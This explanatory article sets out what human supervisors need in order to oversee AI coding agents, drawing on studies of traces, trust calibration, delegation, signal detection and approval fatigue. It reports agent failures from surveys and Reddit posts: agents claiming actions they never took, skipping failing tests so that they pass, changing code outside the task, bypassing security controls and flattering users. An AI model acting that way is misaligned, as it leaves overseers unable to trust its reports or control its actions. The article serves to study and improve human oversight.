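# What skills human supervisors need to oversee AI agents effectively

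## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on real files, websites or systems. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent told to repair a program will search its files, change some of them, run the program, read the error messages and try again, perhaps without asking anyone a question. The agent's supervisor is the person responsible for that work, who can instruct, check, correct or stop the agent.

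Researchers don't agree on what counts as an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions, while other researchers also require that it make its own plans. Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programming, because programmers adopted agents first. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the nearly one million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that Anthropic sampled from customers of its Claude models.

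### The agent's loop and its trace

Suppose a firm's billing program sometimes charges a customer twice when a card payment times out. A developer asks a coding agent to find the cause, fix it, and add a test that would catch the fault if it came back. A skilled programmer would need about two hours, which is a measure of the task's difficulty, but the agent may finish far sooner. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only one in a thousand of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, as of January 2026.

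*TrajMark* (2026), a paper on coding-agent records, describes the loop in which the agent works. The agent observes the state of the files, gets the next decision from a language model, runs a tool, records the action and its result, and then repeats these steps. The resulting record, called the trace, contains the agent's stated reasoning, its actions, the tool results and any summaries it writes. In the billing case, a trace might open with a sentence about looking for the code that retries payments, followed by a search command and a list of matching files. Dozens of entries later, it would end with a test result and a short paragraph in which the agent says the fault is fixed.

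Agent traces vary a good deal in length and character. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 of them. On one shared set of 110 tasks, the average run took from 13 to 54 actions, depending on the model and its settings. The paper also compared 60 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by no more than one percentage point. Every pair differed reliably on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, such as how much they explored or how often they ran tests. A supervisor who knows an agent's success rate therefore knows little about how it will approach a task. Behaviour also varies with the effort setting. One Claude model looked over its workspace after its last edit in 13% of runs at the lowest setting and 67% at the highest.

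The reasoning in a trace also doesn't always match the actions beside it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents are built, cites earlier work on three agents whose stated thoughts did not match their actions in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. These mismatches were associated with failure. At the upper rate, a trace of fifty steps would contain two or three of them.

### How this differs from using a tool

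A developer writing code by hand makes every decision and sees each effect as it happens, but a developer using an agent shares the decisions with it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A language model classified the decisions by reading transcripts, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of error would not change the overall pattern.

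In the billing case, the developer decides that double charges must stop, but the agent chooses whether to retry a payment of unknown status, drop it, or hold it for a person to review. Customers may care more about that choice than about anything in the original instruction, and the supervisor is responsible for it despite not having made it. Much of the supervisor's work is settling such choices beforehand or finding them afterwards.

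### What developers do in practice

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents in their jobs and found four forms of oversight work.

One part of supervision takes place before any particular task. The developer sets permissions, writes standing instructions about the code, and rules out some actions altogether. For example, the developer might bar the agent from the live payment database. Participants differed widely in how much of this they did. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings.

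In joint planning, the developer and agent draft a plan for the task, discuss it, and divide the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Sometimes the developer writes a few crucial lines of code by hand to show what is wanted. The hard part is knowing how much to spell out, since an agent may miss a requirement that a human colleague would take for granted.

Monitoring means following the agent's actions or reasoning as it works, and pausing or stopping it when needed. The participants rarely did this, and when they did, they skimmed or relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one participant had to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

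The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. They read the changed code, ran tests and asked for repairs. After each repair they felt obliged to check everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. One developer approved every line of code destined for a larger system, while another was happy to leave the agent alone on a prototype needed only for a demonstration.

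Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers seek efficient rather than perfect oversight. Their participants treated the agreed plan as a fair account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and mostly trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems right, but each shortcut is only as good as the plan, test, summary or agent it depends on. For example, an agent's own test for the billing fault might try one repeated payment but never two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, mentions follow-up work in which agents did substantially worse when they were scored on the whole of their work and not just on what an algorithm could check.

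The study has limits that affect how far its findings generalise. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the authors did, although the other five described similar experiences. The interviews date from July and August 2025. The researchers acknowledge that the division into stages comes partly from their questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. The study also relied on what people said they do, and did not measure how many faults they catch.

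The study's most serious limitation is probably the small size of the tasks. On production software, participants usually gave agents small jobs, which one participant estimated took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. The paper suggests this may be why so few participants monitored the agents, so the findings don't show that monitoring is unnecessary when an agent works for forty minutes on a payment system.

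### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met a version of this problem decades ago in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, and called it supervisory control. A person sets the initial conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs the process. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) takes the term from the likeness to a manager whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions and send back summaries. It describes a five-step cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience to plan better. Sheridan's *Automation* makes diagnosing problems a separate function, between monitoring and intervening.

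The developers' four forms of work fit this cycle fairly well, though the emphasis differs. A refinery keeps running, so checking it mostly means watching it. A coding agent's task ends with something the supervisor can read, which helps explain why review was so prominent in the interviews. Sheridan and Hennessy also warn that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is.

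*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known criticism of having people supervise automated systems. It describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure usually means that something unusual has happened, so the person taking over needs more skill than average, but automation has removed the daily practice that would have maintained that skill.

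Bainbridge argues that automation weakens two kinds of knowledge operators need. The first is a general understanding of the process, which fades without use and is hard to teach in a classroom because people develop it by acting and seeing what follows. The second is a current picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who must step in suddenly has no such picture. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. Bainbridge reports a further worry that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

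Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to agents better than others. A supervisor can stop a coding agent and spend an hour reading its trace, whereas a pilot cannot pause a flight to study a problem. But the gaps in understanding seem similar. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues struggled to change even a font size in code an agent had written. Another had released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after judging that the lines "looked legit". Bainbridge offers more argument than measurement, and how much skill people lose is a separate empirical question. Organizations hoping to save on staff may still find that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to intervene, requires the most spending on training that person.

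### Measuring how well a supervisor catches faults

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well someone finds faults, because counting correct judgements is not enough. Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 pieces of agent work, of which 50 contain a fault. The base rate, the share of items that are faulty, is 5%.

| | Supervisor flags it | Supervisor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
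| Faulty work | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Sound work | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correct passes) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the supervisor flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items wrongly flagged, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. This supervisor is right about 895 of the 1,000 items. Someone who approved every item without reading it would be right about 950 but would miss all 50 faulty items.

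The base rate also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Here 40 of the 135 flags are correct, about 30%. If the agent improves until only 1% of its work is faulty, and the supervisor still catches the same share of faults and wrongly flags the same share of sound work, about one flag in thirteen will be correct. The supervisor will then spend most of their effort looking for faults that do not exist, and might stop raising flags.

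Two things determine the hit and false alarm rates. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell faulty work from sound work. The criterion is how much suspicion it takes before the person raises an alarm. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to separate them. Imagine that each item produces some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, higher on average for faulty items but with overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

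d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the supervisor in the table, d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. A d′ of 0 would mean the supervisor cannot tell faulty work from sound work.

The usual measure of the criterion, c, is its distance from the neutral point midway between the two averages, calculated as −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. In the example, c is 0.22, a slight lean towards passing things. A much warier colleague with the same d′, and so equally good at telling good work from bad, could catch 95% of the faults but would also flag about 32% of the sound work. A more trusting colleague with the same d′ could keep false alarms below 2% but would catch only half the faults.

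The remedy for a poor result depends on whether the problem lies in sensitivity or in the criterion. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their criterion changes, not because their sensitivity declines. Teaching those inspectors to recognise faults would not address the usual cause. After radiologists found that part of their disagreement over X-rays came from different criteria, they were advised to go through all the images with a low threshold for suspicion and then re-examine the suspect ones with a high threshold.

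The formula assumes that both sets of suspicion values follow bell curves with equal spread. The equal spread is often doubtful. Yes-or-no judgements can't be used to test these assumptions, but reviewers' ratings of their confidence on a scale can.

### Skill, and what the supervisor has to work with

A supervisor may have a low d′ for reasons other than a lack of skill. The developer reviewing the billing repair may have seen only the agent's closing summary, or had only four minutes to review changes to nine files. Another developer may spot the fault but lack the authority to block the release. The first case would count as poor sensitivity and the second as a hit, but customers would be charged twice in both.

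Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably reduce risk only if they have the power to change what the system does or causes, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. A stop button that does not work gives a supervisor no power. Self-control depends on the job as well as the person, since some work is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. The law increasingly requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but an employer can appoint a supervisor and still provide hardly any of these conditions.

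In the interviews with developers, one participant worked with agents that another team had set up, and believed that team had also chosen the model. More training would not have given the participant a say in that choice. An employer could estimate how much of a result is due to skill by giving several supervisors the same trace, time and powers, and comparing their results. It could then estimate the effect of those conditions by changing them while keeping the same supervisor.

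## Deciding what to delegate and within what limits

Before an agent starts work, its supervisor decides whether to give it the task and how much freedom to allow it. A sound decision depends on how often the agent gets that kind of task wrong, how well the supervisor could do or check the work, and how much harm an error would do. People seldom weigh these factors explicitly. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of people who can either carry out an operation themselves or hand it to an agent, builds on an earlier framework in which willingness to delegate depends on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Trust had the strongest correlation with people's preferences, so the quality of their decisions depends heavily on whether that trust is accurate.

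### When trust fits the agent

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed decades of research on how people come to rely on machines. They treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine or person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the classic model, in which people tend to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves.

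Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

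Resolution is how precisely a supervisor's trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose a supervisor regards an agent that succeeds at half its tasks as "fairly good" and one that succeeds at 95% as "good". Their trust might be about right on average, but they would probably give both agents much the same freedom.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A developer with high functional specificity might let an agent write tests unattended but not touch the code that processes payments. Temporal specificity means that trust changes when the agent's capability changes, for instance after the supplier replaces the underlying model. This is hard to achieve because, according to earlier research cited in *Belief Updating and Delegation*, beliefs about an AI system often lag behind its true performance.

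Lee and See also note that trust in automation can rest on its record (performance), how it works (process) or what its designers built it for (purpose). Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. Supervisors of agents often have little to go on besides a success rate, and Badertdinov and Golubev found that agents with nearly equal success rates can work in quite different ways.

### What review costs and what it saves

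Even well-calibrated trust doesn't settle how much checking to do. A small cost model helps. Let e be the share of the agent's tasks that contain an error, and L the loss when an error gets through. Unreviewed work then costs, on average:

eL

Review costs r for each task and catches a share c of the errors, each of which costs k to repair. The rest get through. Reviewed work costs:

r + e(1 − c)L + eck

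Suppose an agent gets one billing repair in ten wrong. Each error that gets through costs $500, reviewing a task costs $10, and correcting a caught error costs $30. Without review, errors cost an average of $50 per task. If a reviewer checks every task and catches 40% of the errors, the average cost falls to $41.20 ($10 for the review, $30 for missed errors and $1.20 for corrections). If the reviewer catches only 20%, the average cost is $50.60 ($10 + $40 + $0.60), and the firm would do slightly better without the review.

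Rearranging the two expressions shows that review pays only when c is greater than r / [e(L − k)], which is about 21% here. This threshold rises as the agent makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 2%, even a reviewer who caught every error would cost slightly more than they saved (10.60 against 10). But if each error cost 50,000 dollars, catching just over one in a hundred would justify the review. Deciding whether to review an agent's work therefore requires estimates of the loss from an error and the reviewer's catch rate, as well as the agent's error rate. Measuring the catch rate takes a test with known faults.

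The model leaves out false alarms. The three reviewers in the signal detection example above are equally good at telling faulty work from sound work but differ in wariness. If each false alarm costs 30 dollars to investigate and the other figures stay the same, the total is about 25 dollars per task with the first reviewer, who catches 80% of faults and flags 10% of sound work. It is about 24 dollars with the wary reviewer (95% and 32%) and about 37 dollars with the trusting one (50% and 2%). When errors are this expensive compared with false alarms, a supervisor should lean towards suspicion.

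The model also treats every error as equally serious and equally easy to catch, and assumes that review never makes sound work worse. Both assumptions look doubtful on the evidence below. The model omits the option of doing the task by hand, which takes the supervisor's time and incurs losses from the supervisor's own errors. To weigh that option, supervisors have to know how good they are at the task themselves.

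### Misjudging one's own ability

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested whether people know when to hand a task over. Participants labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each, and earned five cents per correct answer. An image classifier, GoogLeNet Inception v3, labelled 77% correctly, while people working alone averaged about 72%. Another group could pass any photograph to the classifier, knowing its overall accuracy but not its answer. They averaged 74%, which was not reliably better than working alone and was below the 77% they would have scored by handing over every photograph.

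The researchers then simulated the reverse arrangement, substituting a person's answer whenever the classifier's confidence score fell below average human accuracy. Accuracy rose to 87%, close to the 90% possible if every photograph had gone to whichever of the two had it right. People's answers could therefore improve accuracy, but people were poor at deciding which photographs to answer themselves.

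Reluctance to use the machine doesn't explain this. In a second experiment, with 453 people, the researchers advised one group to delegate whenever they were less than fully certain, and applied the same rule automatically for another group. The share of photographs delegated rose from 13% to about 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation. On the harder photographs, people's certainty was almost unrelated to difficulty, so they delegated the wrong ones even when following a sensible rule. In a later experiment, one group saw the correct answer and the classifier's answer after every photograph, but this made no detectable difference. Participants in that experiment were much less accurate overall, so it may not be a fair test of feedback.

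In a study by Fügener and colleagues, people's knowledge of what they knew, or metaknowledge, was useful overall but failed on the hard cases, where delegation can help most. Of the photographs they kept rather than delegated, they labelled 43% correctly at the lowest of four certainty levels and 87% at the highest. The study's conclusion that people lack metaknowledge is therefore a little too strong.

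The journal version appeared in 2022, and the classifier is older. Labelling a photograph is also very different from supervising an agent through fifty steps. A later study, *Knowing (Not) to Know*, is closer to professional work, and its results are more encouraging. Domain experts made repeated predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI system. Those who were first told how the system generally reached its predictions judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. They benefited mainly when the explanation showed that the system's logic differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence. Nobody can explain a coding agent's logic so neatly, so it is unclear how much of this would apply to coding agents.

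### Misjudging the task

A supervisor also has to estimate the agent's error rate on the particular task, and a task's difficulty for people is an unreliable guide. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) call the boundary of AI competence jagged because AI can do one task well and another badly even when the two seem equally hard to a professional. They ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using the spring 2023 version of GPT-4.

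About half the consultants developed a new shoe and a plan to sell it, work that pretests had shown to be within GPT-4's competence. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the 18 subtasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher.

The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The correct answer depended on details in the interview notes that GPT-4 tended to miss, though a spreadsheet seemed to hold all the necessary data. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 plus training videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

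With about 120 people in each AI group, the gap between 70.6% and 60% could be chance (comparing the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08), so the training may not have done any harm, but it evidently didn't prevent the errors. The trained group was also the fastest, averaging 26 minutes against 38 for the group without AI, and its answers were rated the most coherent. A manager who judged the recommendations by their coherence would have preferred the group that was most often wrong. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary published when the study appeared in a journal, attributes the failures to consultants trusting GPT-4's analysis and following it to the wrong conclusion.

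The researchers picked the brand case because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are. Today's agents are far more capable and might well solve this one. But each new model changes which tasks AI can do well, so what a supervisor learned about the last model may no longer be true. I expect this problem to continue with future models, though the experiment did not test it.

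### Taking part in the plan

Many agents can draft a plan before they act, which seems to let the supervisor check early whether the agent has understood the task. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older model much weaker than current ones. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. Half the participants could edit the agent's plan, and half had to accept it. Separately, half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan.

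Participants then said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. In the study by He and colleagues, trust counted as calibrated when someone trusted a fully adequate plan or distrusted an inadequate one. By that measure, people were right about half the time, whether or not they had taken part in planning. Most people trusted whatever plan they had, so between 75% and 97% of each group judged correctly on the three tasks where the agent's original plan was sound, but only between 3% and 27% did on the three where it was flawed.

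People who could edit the plans often made them worse. Of these 121 people, 104 altered at least one plan, and the three plans that were sound to begin with lost quality on average. When the agent ran unattended, it set the alarms correctly for 95% of those who had left the plan alone and 75% of those who could edit it. Editing helped in the currency task, where the original plan put two transactions in one step and the agent therefore carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it.

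Even with a correct plan, the agent in the trip task tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded about 5% of the time when it ran unattended and about 22% of the time when people could correct it along the way. Taking part in planning also made the task more mentally demanding and frustrating for people.

The participants were online workers who had only a few pence at stake and had to learn the plan format first. A developer who knows the payment code would probably edit a plan for it more skilfully. Even so, the result suggests a risk for the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who treated an agreed plan as a fair account of what the agent had done. Reading a plan helps only if the supervisor can recognise a bad one, and a supervisor who can't may do more harm than good by changing it.

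### How delegated work goes wrong

Laboratory tasks show how people misjudge an agent, but not what tends to go wrong when they use one for real work. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect or want, and excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A language model classified the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

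| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It changes things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It expresses more certainty than it has grounds for |
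| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customer data |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It passes a check without achieving the purpose |

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running models on their own machines. When the researchers checked the classifier against human judgements, its labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures. Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from about 31% of reports to 21%, while termination and resource failures rose, perhaps because people now hand over larger tasks.

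Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, first asking them to recall a delegation failure of their own. Only 36 described a specific one, and the answers together covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read scenarios for five of the categories, and every category turned out to have happened to someone. Excessive flattery or apology had happened to 13 of the 16 people asked about it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. So a supervisor who estimates an agent's error rate from memory is likely to leave out whole kinds of failure. A written log, kept by type of task, should give a better estimate.

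Survey participants expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Bypassing a security control, for example, ranked among the most severe failures and among those people thought they would probably miss. These are impressions formed from short scenarios, with only 14 to 17 people rating each category, and nobody measured what participants would catch in real work. If these impressions are right, the earlier calculation overstates the benefit of review. Suppose half the errors cost 100 dollars and half cost 900, which keeps the average at 500. A reviewer who catches 60% of the cheap ones and 20% of the expensive ones still catches 40% overall, but reviewed work now costs 49.20 dollars per task instead of 41.20, which is barely better than no review.

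People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it. But people can only report the failures they noticed, so experienced users could also be underestimating the ones they missed.

### Writing the brief

The supervisor's main chance to prevent these failures is the brief, the instruction that starts the task. A good brief states the goal, the task's limits and assumptions, what the agent may do without asking, and when it must stop. For the billing repair, it might contain the following:

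| Part | What the brief might state | Reported failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No customer pays twice after a timeout, and a payment that really failed can still go through | Passing the check but missing the purpose (1.9%), stopping early (4.5%) |
| Limits | Change only the retry code and its tests | Expanding the task (7.5%) |
| Assumptions | The payment provider recognises a repeated reference number; confirm this first and report back if it is false | Misstating what exists (3.2%), keeping a plan that events have overtaken (0.5%) |
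| Permissions | Read any code and run tests on dummy accounts, but ask before adding software and never open the live payment database | Taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%), exposing information (2.5%) |
| Stopping conditions | Stop after three failed attempts or 40 minutes, or if the repair requires a decision about payments of unknown status | Running without progress (15.4%), excessive use of resources (9.1%) |

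Supervisors should state the goal as the result they want and include any test of it. One Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. Supervisors should also list assumptions separately, because an agent can act on a false one for a long time before anyone finds out. Another user spent a long time reviewing plans that repeatedly included unnecessary components, such as a new email service for a system that already had one.

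Stopping conditions are easy to forget, because a human colleague who was getting nowhere would normally say so. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey now sets explicit limits on time and attempts, and tells the agent to write no code until they have agreed on the scope. The last condition in the billing brief instead leaves the choice about payments of unknown status to the supervisor.

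An agent can break a limit even when it is written down. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of the reported failures, departures from the expected course 11.5%, and false accounts of what the agent had done 10.3%. Clearer instructions will only partly help with these failures, which together make up more than a third of the total. Where a breach would do serious harm, the supervisor should remove the agent's access. The billing agent, for example, should have no password for the live database, whatever its instructions. Users who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced one favoured better instructions and more checking. Mittal and colleagues describe the second group as more pragmatic. That may be so, but the survey did not measure whether either group's remedies worked, and ignored instructions were the most common of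 the three failures above.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that checkpoints belong before steps that are consequential, hard to reverse or highly uncertain, or that affect people other than the one who delegated them. A payment, for example, should be checked before it goes out. They also warn that constant requests for approval produce habit and fatigue, so supervisors should decide which steps matter rather than write a brief that requires permission for everything. Because an agent's actions can affect other people, L in the cost comparison should include the customer's loss as well as the firm's.

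Supervisors may have trouble finding out which of these limits their tools support. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agent systems, chosen because they were relatively detailed. Forty clearly showed how the agent gets access to its tools, but only six clearly showed where checkpoints fall, and only two clearly showed how to recover from a wrong action. Some systems may have these controls without documenting them. Still, a supervisor who can't confirm that an action is reversible should write the brief as though it isn't.

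## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Some of the limits in a brief take effect only while the agent is working. The billing agent must ask before adding software, so it pauses before installing a package and sends the supervisor an approval request. The request shows the next action, usually a command with a short description, and the supervisor allows or refuses it. Each decision takes seconds, and a long task can involve hundreds of them.

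How much protection approval gives depends on whether supervisors notice the requests they should refuse, and experiments suggest that they often don't. People tend to go along with automated systems, and harmful requests are so rare that refusing is seldom the right decision.

### Following wrong advice and missing what goes unflagged

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having access to better information, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

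Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka's NASA report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes in detail. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button when the plane passed certain points or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the map and gauges were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong.

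The aid gave no message for six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students with only the instruments missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%).

The 41% is more informative than the 65%, which has no comparison group because students without the aid had no wrong advice to follow. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. So a person with automation bias can do better on average than someone with no automation and still do badly on the few occasions when the automation fails, which are the reason for having a supervisor.

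The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed the wrong ones. As Lee and See noted, people's reliance on an aid does not always match their trust in it.

Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert, although they had five other indicators to check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. This suggests that supervisors' own accounts are a poor measure of how carefully they check.

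Approval requests can lead supervisors to make both errors. The agent proposes an action and often gives a reason for it, which amounts to advice to approve. A supervisor who expects a request before anything dangerous may also assume that whatever the agent does without asking is safe.

### Better AI and less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check an AI's work less when the AI is better. The 181 professional recruiters in the experiment each read 44 job applications and judged the candidates' mathematical ability, and their answers were checked against real test scores. Some recruiters worked alone, while others received AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and knew which kind they had. Those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application and followed the recommendations more often than those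 with the 75% AI, even though accuracy earned them a bonus.

Dell'Acqua also found that recruiters with the weaker AI made better decisions, but this result is much less certain. The difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, not on the simple count of right and wrong decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The better AI alone would have scored 85%, so the recruiters lowered its accuracy by overruling it when it was right. Collins suspects that the accuracy difference would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

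The experiment suggests that people put in less effort as the AI improves, but it gives no good reason to prefer a worse AI. It also shows that effort alone isn't enough, because a supervisor who reads every request closely may still refuse the wrong ones.

An annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Refusing an agent's action often takes extra work too, because the supervisor has to work out what the agent should do instead, whereas allowing it takes one keystroke.

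### Experts doing their own work

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed research on AI systems that explain their recommendations in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own field.

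This is encouraging for a developer who knows the payment code well. But there were only thirteen studies, and expertise and realism mostly occurred together, so it is hard to tell which one helped. An expert considering a single diagnosis is also in a different position from one reviewing the fortieth command of the afternoon. And the pilots shut down their engines despite being experts doing a realistic task.

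### How approval fatigue arises

Approval fatigue is the drift towards allowing everything after many approval requests. Tiredness and boredom probably contribute, but people who never got tired would still tend to drift this way because requests that should be refused are rare.

Suppose 1 request in 500 is harmful, and a supervisor refuses 60% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Over 5,000 requests, the results would be roughly as follows:

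| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 250 | 4,740 | 4,990 |

Only 6 of about 256 refusals, or 1 in 43, are right, and the rest delay the work needlessly. Fewer than one approval in a thousand does any harm, so nearly all of the supervisor's experience teaches them to approve.

A supervisor who learns that lesson will demand stronger grounds for suspicion before refusing, which signal detection theory calls a change of criterion. If they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before but now refuse only 1% of the harmless ones, they will catch about 33% of the harmful ones. Nearly seven harmful actions will then get through instead of four. The supervisor may still feel they have improved, because the work goes faster and 1 refusal in 16 is now right.

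Reading 5,000 requests at 16 seconds each also takes about 22 hours, or nearly four hours for every harmful action stopped. That may still be worth it if one of those actions would have wiped a customer database, but it won't feel worth it on an ordinary day. These figures are illustrative, and the share of harmful requests will vary with the agent and the task, but supervisors will be inclined to approve requests whenever harm is rare.

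### What users do with approval requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a perfect supervisor in the example above would approve 99.8%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they give plans more thought, but someone may also reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way.

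As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62% of users had either switched off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

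Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

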